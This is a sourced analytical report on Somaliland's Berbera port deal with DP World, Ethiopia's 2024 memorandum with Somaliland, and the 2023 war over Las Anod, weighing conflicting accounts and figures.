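Even so, $442 million was a huge amount for Somaliland. The government's budget was about $81 million in 2011 and $281 million in 2024, at market exchange rates, so the sum was almost certainly larger than its entire budget in 2016. But DP World spent the money gradually. It took over the port in March 2017 and began the expansion in October 2018. Capital Ethiopia's *Berbera port shares offer swept off without gov't notice* (2022) quotes DP World's chief executive at Berbera as saying that it had spent about $214 million by June 2022, which is around $40 million a year since the takeover.

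President Irro put DP World's total investment at $400 million in February 2025, according to Horn Tribune's *DP World invests $400 million to develop Berbera Port* (2025). He may also have been counting the free zone, because the second phase of the port has made little visible progress. DW's *At Port of Berbera, Dubai invests in Horn of Africa shipping* reported in December 2022 that work was under way to extend the quay to 1,000 metres and add seven cranes. Three years later, Nanyang Technological University's *DP World launches shipping corridor between Dubai and Somaliland* (2025) still described the second phase as planned.

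### How Ethiopia lost its share

Ethiopia joined the venture on paper in March 2018. DP World gave up 14 percentage points and Somaliland five to make room for it.

| Date | DP World | Somaliland | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 65% | 35% | None |
| March 2018 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| June 2022 | 65% | 35% | None |

Somaliland's finance minister, Saad Ali Shire, told Capital Ethiopia in 2022 that the offer of a stake in the port had come with a deadline and conditions, including that Ethiopia help pay for construction. He said Ethiopia never did, so the offer expired and DP World financed the port alone. Ethiopian officials, speaking anonymously, replied that the parties had never signed a binding document and that Somaliland had not formally told them the stake was gone. Both accounts may be accurate, since an offer can lapse without a signed contract. Terrefe adds that Ethiopia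 was fighting a war in its north at the time.

Who owns the port seems to matter, although Shire said that it did not as long as the port was efficient. As a shareholder, Ethiopia would have earned something from every container it sent through Berbera and had a reason to finish the customs agreement that its traders need. Without a stake, it can keep Berbera as a threat to use in bargaining with Djibouti.

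### The road, the free zone and British money

Containers for Ethiopia also need a decent road. The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development put $90 million into the route from Berbera to Tog Wajaale, on the Ethiopian border, and Britain spent $23 million on a bypass around Hargeisa. In Ethiopia, the transport ministry signed a memorandum with DP World in May 2021. DP World (2021) spoke of investing up to $1 billion with partners along the corridor, but the memorandum only allowed formal talks to begin.

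DP World and the government opened a free zone next to the port in March 2023. Companies there get tax incentives and can apply for licences at a single office. Parliament had to pass new laws on special economic zones and the companies in them. The first big tenant was IFFCO, an Emirati food company that planned an edible oil packing plant, according to Dubai Media Office's *DP World and Somaliland Government open Berbera Economic Zone*. About a dozen other companies had registered by then, though registering costs much less than building a factory.

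British International Investment (BII), a development finance company owned by the British government, became a minority investor in the port in early 2022. Terrefe puts its share at 6%. BII invested through a partnership with DP World, so its share probably comes out of DP World's 65%. Terrefe also links a $320 million British investment to Berbera, but BII's *Africa Gateway* shows that this was the initial commitment for three ports, Berbera, Dakar in Senegal and Sokhna in Egypt.

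### The Emirati base

In 2017 Somaliland accepted an Emirati bid to build a military base near Berbera, on the site of an old Soviet one. Terrefe cites research describing the terms as a free 36-year concession. According to robertk.space's *Donor influence in Berbera in 2019*, Somaliland expected the Emirates in return to accept its passport, help it fight piracy, terrorism and illegal fishing, and invest in the airport, the town and the road. By 2019 little of this had happened, and builders had made only a slow start on the base.

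The base is now much further along. Middle East Eye's *UK government co-owns Somaliland port at centre of Horn of Africa crisis* used satellite images to identify a nearly finished military port, a deep-water dock and aircraft hangars beside a four-kilometre runway. It reports that the Emirates use a chain of such bases, including the one at Berbera, to supply the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The Emirates deny arming the group. A DP World employee told the news agency AFP that twenty planes land there some weeks and none in others, and that the port's staff do not know what they carry (Boursorama, *Le port de Berbera, atout à risque du Somaliland*, 2026).

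BII calls the commercial port "entirely unconnected" to the base, which is ten kilometres away. But researchers whom Terrefe cites consider the two sites interlinked, and he expects military and civilian traffic to share the roads and the airport. If Israeli forces used the Emirati base, a missile aimed at them could also put the port out of action. The leader of the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, has said he would treat any Israeli presence in Somaliland as a military target.

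### How a company contracts with an unrecognised government

The parties to a commercial contract do not have to be recognised states. They can choose a third country's law and agree to have private arbitrators settle any dispute, so neither side has to trust the other's courts. Arbitration also helps Somaliland because a foreign court may refuse to hear a government that its own country does not recognise.

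DP World's 2016 announcement does not specify a governing law or a place of arbitration. The company's older concession in Djibouti is a likely model. English law governed that contract, and disputes went to the London Court of International Arbitration, according to The Free Zone Channel. For Berbera, the company hired Ashurst (Legal Monitor's *Ashurst advises DP World on landmark 30 year concession* (2016)) and the government hired Simmons & Simmons (Legal Monitor's *Firm Advises the Government of Somaliland on Port Concession with DP World* (2016)), both international law firms that know this kind of clause well.

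But Djibouti also shows that a good contract may offer little protection. Its government seized DP World's container terminal in February 2018. DP World won several arbitration cases, but Djibouti, a recognised state with a UN seat, still refused to pay, according to the Charter Cities Institute's *CCI Notes on the Port of Berbera Somaliland* (2022). An award against Somaliland could also be hard to collect, because the winner would have to find property to seize and Somaliland owns very little abroad.

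DP World's protection at Berbera is mostly commercial. It spends in stages, so it never has the full $442 million at risk. Seizing the port would also hurt Somaliland's government. It would have to find another experienced operator willing to work in a territory that nearly every state considers part of Somalia, and a long interruption would cut off its customs revenue. Insurance is a harder problem, but state-owned investors such as DP World and BII can carry more of the political risk themselves than a private shipping company could, which may be why they were the ones to invest.

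### What the port handles now

The best independent evidence comes from an evaluation by two consultancies, Itad and Steward Redqueen, which used trade data and interviews. Duale summarises it in *Somaliland port expansion cuts costs, boosts trade, UK-backed study finds*. The evaluators did not work for DP World, but they were not wholly disinterested, because Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which owns BII, commissioned the work (FCDO, *Evaluating the impact of British International Investment’s infrastructure portfolio*, 2025).

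Port capacity and traffic are measured in TEU, where one TEU is a standard twenty-foot container.

| Measure | Before | After | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly container capacity | 150,000 TEU | 500,000 TEU | Evaluators |
| Time a ship spends in port | 64 hours (2018) | 25 hours (2024) | Evaluators |
| Share of regional trade | 9% (2017) | 14% (2024) | Evaluators |
| Containers moved per hour | 7 | 30 (2022) | DW, from the port |
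| Cargo volume | 2017 level | 35% higher | DP World |

The gains in speed are convincing. DP World's claim that vessel productivity rose by 300% roughly matches the figures for containers per hour, and the World Bank's port index for 2022 put Berbera among the best performers in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Hiiraan Online (2023). Light traffic also helps, because ships leave sooner when they don't have to queue.

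Traffic is much less impressive. The port's management told AFP in early 2026 that Berbera handled about 130,000 TEU a year, against roughly 1.2 million in Djibouti. Berbera's traffic fills 26% of the new capacity and would have fitted within the old port's stated capacity. DP World's 35% growth in cargo also looks modest. Nanyang Technological University (2024) already cited that figure in June 2024, and it works out at less than 5% a year over the seven years from 2017.

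The evaluators attribute some of the unused capacity to the Red Sea crisis. The Houthis have attacked ships near the strait since late 2023, and in June 2024 MSC, a giant shipping line, suspended its calls at Berbera and Djibouti. But the port was quiet before the attacks. In 2022, Durham University's *Waiting for Ethiopia* reported that container ships came infrequently.

The absence of Ethiopian trade explains more. Djibouti still carries about 95% of Ethiopia's trade, according to Middle East Eye, which leaves at most 5% for Berbera and every other route combined. DP World told fDi Intelligence that it was handling humanitarian cargo for Ethiopia and whatever Ethiopian exports it could win. Nanyang Technological University's 2024 figure for Ethiopian imports through Berbera, up to $700 million, is hard to reconcile with this. It would be more than half of the imports Somaliland's customs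 recorded that year, so it may include goods that Somaliland's merchants buy and resell across the border.

Regular transit needs an agreement on customs, insurance and permits for trucks. Talks on such an agreement stalled in January 2024, after a separate memorandum on Ethiopian access to the sea angered Somalia, but had resumed by late 2025. The director of Somaliland's port authority told AFP that an agreement would raise the port's activity by 80%. If container traffic grew by that much, Berbera would handle about 234,000 TEU, still less than half its capacity.

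The British government had expected far more. In 2018 its aid department forecast that container demand, apparently across the region, would grow fourfold to nearly 2.5 million TEU by 2035, and that the corridor would attract up to $500 million in private investment. Terrefe calls the department's projections for Berbera overly optimistic because they gave too little weight to political instability in Ethiopia and tension within Somaliland.

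### Jobs and government income

The evaluators found that the port and the free zone supported about 2,490 jobs in 2024, whereas officials in Somaliland credit the port with tens of thousands. The port and the free zone also added $45.1 million to the economy, but the expansion accounted for only $16.7 million of that and 921 of the jobs. Importers and exporters also saved $8.4 million in transport costs. The evaluators put the $16.7 million at 0.4% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $4 billion, but it would be nearly 0.7% of the official 2023 GDP of $2.5 billion. By either measure the gain is small for an investment of this size, although foreigners paid for nearly all of the investment and cheaper imports may have helped households in ways the study could not measure.

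The concession has not visibly changed the government's finances. The government still collects customs duty at Berbera, but the amount depends mainly on what Somalilanders can afford to import. In dollars, the central budget shrank between 2024 and 2026. Ethiopian cargo would bring in less than its volume suggests, because goods in transit normally incur fees but no import duty. The government would gain mainly from those fees and its 35% share of any profit.

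### Land, jobs and the clans of Berbera

The Issa Musa, who fought for control of the port in 1992, are still the largest group in Berbera. Their quarrel with the Habar Je'lo began in the early 1990s, when drought and war drove Habar Je'lo herders to the coast east of the town. Habar Je'lo traders then started using a natural harbour 23 kilometres from Berbera. The two sides later fought over a livestock quarantine station, a cement factory and a road. In March 2016 Issa Musa gunmen ambushed an official vehicle and killed the region's police commander.

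Two months later President Silanyo, a Habar Je'lo, signed the framework agreement with DP World. According to robertk.space, Issa Musa traders and port workers believed the deal was against their interests and complained that nobody had consulted them. The way Berbera's council handled land made the discontent worse. It had already given prime plots to Habar Je'lo, apparently at Silanyo's urging, and then sold or gave others to Habar Awal businesses. Council members also kept some of the best plots for themselves. Desert that had been almost worthless became expensive, and land cases filled the courts.

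*State formation and economic development in post-war Somaliland* concludes that foreign investment in the port risks sparking violent conflict. The risk was real in 2016, but the killing of the police commander and most of the land disputes came before the deal. Somaliland's worst fighting since then has been in the east, far from the port. Some of the money from land sales reached the town. Berbera spent $20 million on public works in 2018, much more than Hargeisa, and the council gave free plots to poor residents.

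The complaint about jobs is better founded. DP World had promised to hire local people, but robertk.space reported in 2019 that it had brought in mostly South Asian workers, who lived in containers near the port. By November 2025 the company claimed to have about 1,300 permanent staff, according to allAfrica's *How a Port Town in Africa Highlights the Potential of Frontier Markets*. That total does not show how many came from Berbera or which clans they belonged to. A Danish study summarised in Saxafi Media's *Berbera's Economic Boom* (2026) finds that the port is creating a new group of salaried workers, property owners and commercial elites. Young people without land or a salary have gained much less.

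### Secrecy and dependence on one company

The government discouraged debate about the deal. On 7 June 2016 police arrested three people at a hotel in Hargeisa who were reportedly organising a discussion of it. One was the spokesman of Waddani's youth wing. When a DP World delegation visited Berbera on 18 June, residents burned tyres in the streets. Police arrested three of them, along with the regional head of the opposition party UCID, whom they accused of planning the protest.

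In the government's defence, it had professional lawyers, and Shire said in 2022 that any change to the shareholding had to go through parliament. That requirement is a formal check, but the lower house in 2016 had been sitting since 2005, so voters had no recent chance to replace the members who were supposed to supervise the deal.

With the automatic extension, the concession runs until 2057. The Rift Valley Institute's *Berbera Port* points out that the port played a key part in forming Somaliland's government, and handing its management to a foreign company changes the bargaining behind that process. In 2015 merchants could make the government cancel a fee because the government ran the port. They can still threaten to withhold customs duty, but a minister probably cannot cancel a joint venture's charges so easily. The deal also exposes Somaliland to decisions made in Dubai and Abu Dhabi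 for unrelated reasons.

However, no local merchant could have paid for the terminal. The loans that kept earlier governments going were a few million dollars each. DP World is also constrained, because it cannot move the quay and Djibouti has shown that a government with a strong enough motive can take over a terminal.

### Somalia's attempts to cancel the deal

Somalia considers Berbera its own port, so in its view only the federal government in Mogadishu can grant a concession there. Before 2022, it declared the agreement void and banned DP World from the country, but the Charter Cities Institute noted that it had no clear means of enforcing this. Somalia has no police, customs officers or courts in Berbera.

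Somalia tried again to cancel the port deal in January 2026, just after Israel had recognised Somaliland and a ship carrying an Emirati-backed Yemeni separatist leader had docked at Berbera. On 12 January its cabinet annulled all agreements with the Emirates, including those made by "regional administrations" and those covering the ports of Berbera, Bosaso and Kismayo, according to Business Recorder's *Somalia annuls all agreements with UAE* (2026). President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud said the Emirates had bypassed his government by dealing with Somalia through several channels (Dawan Africa's *Somalia cancelled UAE agreements to protect sovereignty, says president* (2026)).

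RFI's *Le port de Berbera au coeur des tensions* (2026) reports that Somaliland replied the next day that Somalia had no authority in the matter, and that DP World said it would keep operating the port. Ships continued to arrive. Puntland, which includes Bosaso and which Mogadishu also counts as part of Somalia, rejected the decision too, according to India Seatrade News.

Somalia could not close Berbera's port, but it has had more success in discouraging potential customers. Its anger over the 2024 memorandum helped delay the transit agreement with Ethiopia, and without that agreement the new terminal has little chance of filling up.

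## What did Ethiopia agree to in 2024, and why did recognition not follow?

On 1 January 2024 President Bihi and Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, signed a memorandum of understanding in Addis Ababa. Bihi announced that Ethiopia would lease part of Somaliland's coast for its navy and become the first country to recognise Somaliland. Two days later Ethiopia said it had agreed only to consider recognition. In October 2026, ten months after Israel recognised Somaliland, Ethiopia had still not done so.

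### Two accounts of one document

The two governments did not release the memorandum when they signed it, and no copy appears to have become public since. Somaliland Current's *Ethiopia has forwarded the MoU with Somaliland to the Security Council* (2024) prints a letter that describes the memorandum but does not reproduce it. Outsiders therefore have to compare what each side said about it.

| Subject | Somaliland's account | Ethiopia's account |
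|---|---|---|
| What Ethiopia gets | 20 kilometres of coast for its navy | A naval base and commercial port access |
| For how long | 50 years | "Permanent", though under a lease |
| What Somaliland gets | Formal recognition | Shares in Ethio Telecom or Ethiopian Airlines |
| Recognition | Ethiopia "will formally recognize" Somaliland | Ethiopia will "make an in-depth assessment towards taking a position" |

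Somaliland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave Somaliland's version in *The Republic of Somaliland Government signs Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), issued on the day of the signing. Addis Standard, an Ethiopian news outlet, reported Ethiopia's version on 3 January. The offer of shares came from Redwan Hussien, Abiy's national security adviser. Scott Pegg, a specialist on de facto states, places the coast around Lughaya, west of Berbera, in the De Facto States Research Unit's *The Somaliland-Ethiopia Memorandum of Understanding*. Twenty kilometres is a little over 2% of Somaliland's coastline.

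The accounts conflict on recognition but not on the base. Bihi was also inconsistent about when recognition would come. Pegg quotes him as saying at the signing that Ethiopia would recognise Somaliland "immediately", while TRT World's *Ethiopia signs deal with breakaway Somaliland to secure access to Red Sea* reports him saying it would do so in the near future.

Ethiopia's account changed more. On 2 January Mesganu Arga, a state minister in its foreign ministry, posted Somaliland's statement online and welcomed it, even though it explicitly promised recognition. The phrase "in-depth assessment" appeared the next day. In a letter to the Security Council on 26 January, Ethiopia mentioned neither recognition nor a naval base, only an outlet to the sea on "commercial bases". A Western diplomat briefed on the deal called it a "memorandum of misunderstanding", according to Garowe Online's *No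 sea for Ethiopia without recognition, says Somaliland FM*.

### What each side wanted

In October 2023, thirty years after Ethiopia lost its coast, Abiy said that 150 million people, the population he expected by 2030, could not live in a "geographic prison". His remarks raised fears that he would go to war with Eritrea to get a port. The next month he told parliament that Ethiopia was building a navy and looking for a place to base it, according to Addis Standard's *Somaliland formally acknowledges giving Ethiopia sea access for Naval Forces*.

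Ethiopia could send cargo through Berbera without recognising Somaliland, so trade alone did not require a new bargain over Somaliland's status. E-International Relations' *Ethiopia-Somalia Tensions* (2025) cites an Ethiopian estimate that Berbera could take 12 to 15% of the traffic that goes through Djibouti, which would be useful but would leave Djibouti as the main port. A port operator could not give Ethiopia a naval base, but a lease from Somaliland offered one without a war. The same article describes an Ethiopian elite that regards the country as the leading power in the region and the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden as its natural sphere of influence.

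Somaliland had little besides sea access to offer a country of Ethiopia's size. Its foreign minister, Essa Kayd, said, "Ethiopia needs sea access and we need recognition." He hoped Ethiopian recognition would have a "domino effect", because Western governments had been waiting for an African country to recognize Somaliland first.

Bihi was also in a hurry because he faced an election in November 2024, while Abiy had no such deadline. Pegg thought that recognition before the vote would guarantee Bihi's re-election, and that failing to get it after such a public promise could damage him severely.

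### How the region reacted

Days before the signing, Bihi had met Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, in Djibouti and agreed to resume talks. Somalia's cabinet declared the memorandum "null and void" on 2 January and recalled its ambassador from Ethiopia. JURIST's *Somalia president nullifies agreement granting Ethiopia access to Red Sea* (2024) reports that Mohamud signed a law annulling the memorandum on 6 January. The United States said it recognised Somalia within its 1960 borders. The European Union, Britain, the African Union and the Arab League also backed Somalia's territorial integrity or voiced concern.

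Somalia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said on 11 February that no regional administration, including Somaliland, could make an agreement with another country. In *The Republic of Somaliland Position on Somalia's Claims Regarding the Ethiopia-Somaliland MoU* (2024), released the same day, Somaliland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that two independent nations had made a sovereign decision and needed no third party's approval. Both legal arguments assume an answer to the disputed question of whether Somaliland is a state.

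Somalia could not enforce its law on the coast at Lughaya, so it looked for military partners. Its defence minister signed a framework agreement with Turkey on 8 February, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey confirms Somalia maritime security deal amid Somaliland tensions* (2024). Somalia's parliament approved it by 213 votes to 3 on 21 February, as VOA's *Somalia Announces Defense Deal With Turkey* (2024) reports. Under the agreement, Turkey would help defend Somalia's coast and rebuild its navy for ten years. Mohamud said the agreement was not aimed at any other country, though the vote came seven weeks after the memorandum.

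Somalia also made a defence agreement with Egypt. This worried Ethiopia more, because it was already in a bitter dispute with Egypt over Ethiopia's great dam on the Nile. In August 2024 Ethiopia called the Egyptian presence in the Horn a threat to its national security, and in September Egypt sent heavy weapons to Somalia, according to a timeline by ISIR Think Tank (2025). The leaders of Egypt, Eritrea and Somalia met in Asmara in October and promised to cooperate on security. Somalia had meanwhile expelled senior Ethiopian officials and said Ethiopian troops could not join the next African Union mission against Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government.

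The memorandum also brought protests inside Somaliland. DIIS's *Somaliland at the centre of rising tensions in the Horn of Africa* notes that the coast Bihi had offered is in Awdal. The Awdal State Movement, a mainly Gadabuursi organisation that wants self-government for the region within Somalia, made stopping a foreign base at Lughaya one of its aims. Even if Ethiopia had recognised Somaliland at once, Bihi's government would have had to persuade people in Awdal to accept foreign troops on their coast for fifty years.

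### The Ankara Declaration

Ethiopia neither carried out the memorandum nor dropped it. In June 2024 Abiy's office denied reports that it had revoked the agreement and said the agreement remained in effect, according to allAfrica. In September Kayd told foreign missions in Hargeisa that a formal legal agreement was "imminent", but Garowe Online reported in *Bihi: Somaliland Sea Access MoU with Ethiopia stands, nothing has changed* that Ethiopia stayed largely silent about any progress. Bihi lost the election in November.

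On 11 December Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, brought Abiy and Mohamud together in Ankara. In the joint statement, which appears in Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ankara Declaration* (2024), the two leaders

- reaffirmed their respect for each other's sovereignty and territorial integrity
- agreed to "leave behind differences and contentious issues"
- promised to work out commercial arrangements, such as a lease, to give Ethiopia secure access to the sea "under the sovereign authority" of Somalia
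- set the end of February 2025 as the latest date for starting technical talks, with four months to reach and sign an agreement.

The declaration does not mention Somaliland or the memorandum. SIDRA Institute's *Maritime Access and Sovereignty* (2024) argues that it set the memorandum aside without formally invalidating it. That is a fair reading, because Ethiopia could hardly respect Somalia's territorial integrity, as Somalia defines it, and also recognise Somaliland. But the vague wording meant Abiy did not have to renounce the memorandum in public. Ethiopia and Somalia restored diplomatic relations in January 2025.

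Somaliland's new government insisted that nothing had changed. In Garowe Online's *Our MoU with Ethiopia remains intact, says Somaliland Despite Ankara Declaration*, an official calls the memorandum "binding" but says the previous government was still trying to finalise it through the two parliaments when it left office. A memorandum of understanding normally records what the parties intend and leaves the obligations to a later treaty, which, by the official's account, Somaliland and Ethiopia never concluded.

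### Where the memorandum stands in late 2026

Nobody is carrying out the memorandum, though it has not been formally cancelled. In Garowe Online's *Somalia Says Ankara Declaration Governs Ties With Ethiopia* (2026), a Somali state minister says it is not worth spending much time on whether the memorandum is suspended, abandoned or still active. Somaliland's foreign minister, Abdirahman Dahir Adan Bakal, said in October 2026 that he was ready to discuss Ethiopia's access to the sea, but he gave no terms or timetable when his interviewer asked about the memorandum, Horn Diplomat reported.

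The Ankara talks have not produced a port agreement either, more than a year after the deadline. Mohamud said in October 2026 that Ethiopia could use two or three Somali ports for trade but had not made a formal request, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *مفاجأة في القرن الإفريقي.. الصومال يعرض على إثيوبيا منفذًا إلى البحر*. Somaliland's foreign ministry accused him of contradicting himself, because he had campaigned against the sea access that Somaliland offered in 2024 (Duale, *Somaliland Reaffirms Ethiopia Sea Access Support*). His offer is consistent with his objections, which are to a naval base and to any deal that bypasses Mogadishu.

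That same month Ethiopia's ambassador to Israel, Tesfaye Yetaye Anteneh, explained with unusual directness why his government was holding back. If Ethiopia recognised Somaliland, he said, Somalia would ask it to withdraw its troops, and Al-Shabaab could use the gap to attack Somalia, Somaliland and perhaps Ethiopia. Addis Standard reported that Somaliland's ambassador to Israel had argued a few days earlier that recognition carried "zero security threat", citing Somaliland's record against Al-Shabaab and piracy. That record does not address Anteneh's worry, which concerns Ethiopian soldiers hundreds of kilometres further south.

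### Why the bargain was hard to carry out

Even if Abiy sincerely meant to recognise Somaliland, he would have had good reasons to wait. Somalia would have retaliated as soon as Ethiopia announced recognition, while Pegg estimates that Ethiopia would need at least 10 to 15 years to build a naval base. Waiting also let Abiy see how other countries reacted, and by the autumn Egyptian weapons were arriving in Somalia.

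Somaliland could do little to make him hurry. It could refuse to hand over the coast, and Kayd said that without recognition "nothing is going to happen". Refusing kept Somaliland from giving up land for nothing but could not force Ethiopia to act. Somaliland could not sue at the International Court of Justice either, because only states can bring cases there and Ethiopia had not accepted that Somaliland was one. Closing Berbera to Ethiopian goods would have hurt Somaliland more than Ethiopia, which hardly used the port. In October 2026, Bakal was still offering Ethiopia the port without making recognition a condition.

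Recognition is difficult to grant little by little. DP World could protect itself at Berbera by investing in stages, and Somaliland could have leased the coast a few kilometres at a time, but Ethiopia had no equivalent way to recognise Somaliland gradually. It could open offices, sign agreements and receive Somaliland's president with full honours, but as Pegg notes, citing the scholar James Ker-Lindsay, none of this amounts to recognition while a government insists that it has not recognised the state.

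Ankara then gave Abiy a less damaging alternative. Ethiopia could seek access to the sea from Somalia, keep its troops there and end a quarrel that was helping Egypt. But Somalia's offer was worth less than Somaliland's, because it covered only trade and the ports that Mogadishu could most easily offer are far away. By Pegg's figures, Addis Ababa is 1,416 kilometres by road from Mogadishu, 921 from Berbera and 770 from Djibouti. This may be why Ethiopia has not rushed to make a formal request. So far, the declaration has brought it better relations with Somalia but no new port. Ethiopia could accept this because Djibouti was still handling its trade.

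### Did Ethiopia ever intend to recognise Somaliland?

Ethiopia may never have promised to recognise Somaliland. It published the "in-depth assessment" wording two days after the signing, before Somalia's annulment law and well before the Turkish and Egyptian agreements, so none of these can explain the wording. Garowe Online's *Ethiopia: We are not intending to recognise Somaliland* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Ethiopia told diplomats in the spring of 2024 that it had never promised recognition. On this view, Abiy wanted to pressure Somalia and Djibouti. If so, he partly succeeded, since Mohamud now openly offers him ports.

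Mesganu's post is the best evidence to the contrary. As a state minister in the foreign ministry, he would have been careless to welcome a statement promising recognition if his government had ruled it out. Abiy also kept the memorandum in place for eleven months while Somalia drew closer to Egypt, which is a lot to accept for a bluff. The new wording came a day after Somalia's cabinet rejected the deal, so it could have been a quick retreat. DIIS describes it as a revision of the original terms.

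Abiy most likely wanted to keep the option of recognising Somaliland if the reaction was mild. This would explain why Ethiopia welcomed Somaliland's statement, then promised only an assessment, and still refused to revoke the memorandum. It also fits the fact that Ethiopia held back after Israel recognised Somaliland, when it would no longer have been the first to do so but still had troops in Somalia.

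The text of the memorandum might settle whether Ethiopia promised recognition, but Somaliland has not published it. If the text contained a clear promise, Somaliland had a strong reason to publish it once Ethiopia denied making one, and even more reason after the Ankara declaration. The fact that it did not counts somewhat against Bihi's version, although publishing a confidential agreement would also have angered the one neighbour that had come close to recognising Somaliland.

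## Where has Somaliland's authority broken down?

Somaliland claims all the land inside the old British border but governs only about 70% of it, according to *Israel Recognizes Somaliland*, an African Arguments article by Markus Hoehne, an anthropologist at the University of Göttingen. The rest is in the east, in Sool and Sanaag and around the town of Buhodle. Hoehne (2026) writes in *Why the US should not recognize Somaliland* that the government's authority ends at Oog, an Isaaq town about 85 kilometres west of Las Anod.

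The government lost most of this land in a war in 2023, but it had never firmly controlled much of it. It also has serious trouble in Awdal, in the west, even though it controls every town there. More people died in political and clan violence in Awdal in the year to March 2026 than in Sool and Sanaag combined.

### Why much of the east never accepted independence

Many Dhulbahante see no reason to respect the colonial border. Their leaders refused to sign a protection treaty with Britain, and they backed Mohamed Abdulle Hassan, a cleric whose movement the British defeated only in the early 1920s, according to The Continent's *The faultline in Somaliland’s quest for nationhood*. Crisis Group's *Time for Somaliland and the Dhulbahante to Talk* (2023) points out that the Dhulbahante also fared better than the Isaaq under Siad Barre.

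Dhulbahante leaders signed the declaration of independence in 1991, but two years later they set up their own administration, Hoehne writes in African Arguments (2023). In 1998 they helped to found Puntland, which claims Sool and Sanaag because most of its people share Harti descent with the Dhulbahante and the Warsangeli. Puntland also wanted to rebuild Somalia as a federation, so the Dhulbahante could join it and remain part of Somalia, as they preferred. But shared descent does not prove that people want to live under Puntland's government, and in 2023 the Dhulbahante left Puntland too.

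Puntland took Las Anod in 2003. Somaliland's army, with help from some Dhulbahante militias, took the town from Puntland in late 2007. Opponents of Somaliland then formed one administration in 2009 and another, Khatumo State, in January 2012. These opponents were divided. One armed faction handed its weapons to Somaliland in June 2012 after talks in Dubai, according to Hiraal Institute's *The Las Anod Conflict* (2023).

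From about 2015 Somaliland's administration in Las Anod gained some acceptance. The government put up new buildings, offered local leaders official posts and promised 2% of its budget for developing Sool and Sanaag. Dhulbahante living abroad invested in schools and clinics. In 2017 President Silanyo made a power-sharing agreement with Ali Khalif Galaydh, a prominent Dhulbahante politician, but Crisis Group reports that Silanyo's successor, Muse Bihi, refused to honour it. Many residents seem to have been willing to tolerate Somaliland's government in those years, even though they did not want independence.

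### The uprising in Las Anod

Gunmen had been murdering officials and other prominent people in Las Anod since late 2009. Hoehne put the number of victims at 40 or more in early 2023 and later at about 100, while residents gave Crisis Group an estimate of 120. Nobody has established who ordered the killings. Hoehne considers Al-Shabaab a plausible suspect because it opposes Somaliland's independence and bombed Hargeisa in 2008, but he finds it odd that the group would kill in secret for so long without trying to take over. Some residents blamed the government in Hargeisa. Bihi said 32 suspects were in custody, but this did little to persuade people who thought the authorities had never seriously investigated.

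On 26 December 2022 an assassin killed Abdifatah Abdullahi Abdi, known as Hadrawi, a young Dhulbahante official of the opposition party Waddani. Crowds protested, and when young people threw stones, soldiers fired on them. Hoehne estimates that 10 to 15 people died, based on a hospital worker's account, while DIIS gives a toll of up to 20. On 3 January soldiers killed an armed man who was guarding a business. His relatives attacked the army, which pulled back to the edge of town within two days.

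The Dhulbahante's thirteen highest chiefs then gathered in Las Anod. All but one had stayed away since Somaliland took the town in 2007. A committee of 33 men, representing the clan's branches and the small Fiqishini clan that lives among them, began consultations on 28 January. On 5 February the Dhulbahante leaders declared that their land came under Somalia's authority and called on Somaliland to withdraw its troops.

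Fighting began at about six the next morning. According to DIIS, Somaliland's forces shelled the town and broke up the public announcement of the new administration, SSC-Khaatumo. SSC stands for Sool, Sanaag and Cayn (the area around Buhodle). Crisis Group says each side blamed the other for starting the fighting.

### The war of 2023

The army shelled Las Anod from positions to the north and east. Amnesty International's *Somaliland*, from April 2023, describes indiscriminate shelling that damaged homes, hospitals, schools and mosques, and reports more than 100 dead and 600 injured, including dozens of civilians. The number of deaths was certainly higher. In African Arguments (2023), Hoehne reports over 170 dead in the first ten days and cites hospital records that list roughly another 170 during the heaviest fighting, from late February to mid-May. Most of these people were fighters. The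 total of about 340 leaves out almost all of Somaliland's losses and everyone who died in the final three months.

Estimates of how many people fled are closer together. DIIS gives 185,000, and humanitarian groups cited by Hiiraan Online give between 154,000 and 203,000. About 60,000 of the people who fled crossed into Ethiopia.

An early battle did the government lasting damage. General Mahad Ambashe, a Dhulbahante officer in Somaliland's army, was in Las Anod with about 200 men and had not taken a side. The clan's chiefs told him to choose one or leave. On 25 February their fighters drove him out in a battle between close relatives that killed 51 people. The army then abandoned its posts in eastern Sool to reinforce its positions around the town. Large units from other Harti clans began to arrive only after the battle.

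By late spring Hoehne estimated that 7,000 to 8,000 Harti fighters, four-fifths of them Dhulbahante, faced 6,000 to 8,000 Somaliland soldiers and perhaps 2,000 armed police. He thought a long wait would favour Somaliland, because it could pay its men from customs revenue while the Harti forces relied on donations. The Harti forces attacked instead, and on 25 August Somaliland's army lost its positions and retreated west.

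*SSC Khatumo Defeat Somaliland Forces in Las Anod* (2023), a report by the security consultancy Vates, attributes the defeat to better command on the Harti side, a surge of Harti volunteers and defections by Garhajis soldiers. Garhajis elders had been demanding the presidency for their clan since 2022, so the quarrel over elections may also have weakened the army. Irro, a Garhajis who was then in opposition, later called the outcome a "humiliating defeat", according to African Arguments' *How Las Anod Changed Somaliland’s Case for Recognition*.

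### Who holds the east now

Somalia's government was slow to embrace its new supporters, partly because it was busy fighting Al-Shabaab further south. It recognised SSC-Khaatumo as an interim administration in October 2023, according to CHS Doha. Rift Valley Institute's *SSC-Khaatumo* recounts that the prime minister visited Las Anod in April 2025 and declared SSC-Khaatumo a federal member state. A conference there renamed it the North East State that July. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud attended the swearing-in of its leaders in January 2026, and Somali troops arrived around the same time, according to PISM's *Israel's Recognition of Somaliland Heightens Tensions in the Horn of Africa* (2026). In August the prime minister returned to discuss a base for the Somali army. WardheerNews' *Somaliland Condemns Somali Prime Minister's Visit to Las Anod* (2026) reported that Somaliland condemned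 the visit and appealed to other countries for support.

The North East State claims far more territory than it governs. EUAA's *Sool, Sanaag, Cayn and North-Eastern State (NES)* cites an August 2025 report that the state held only eastern Sool and had no real presence in Sanaag. It has won little support from the Warsangeli there, many of whom remain loyal to Puntland. The table combines EUAA's account of territorial control with figures from ACLED, a database of reported political violence.

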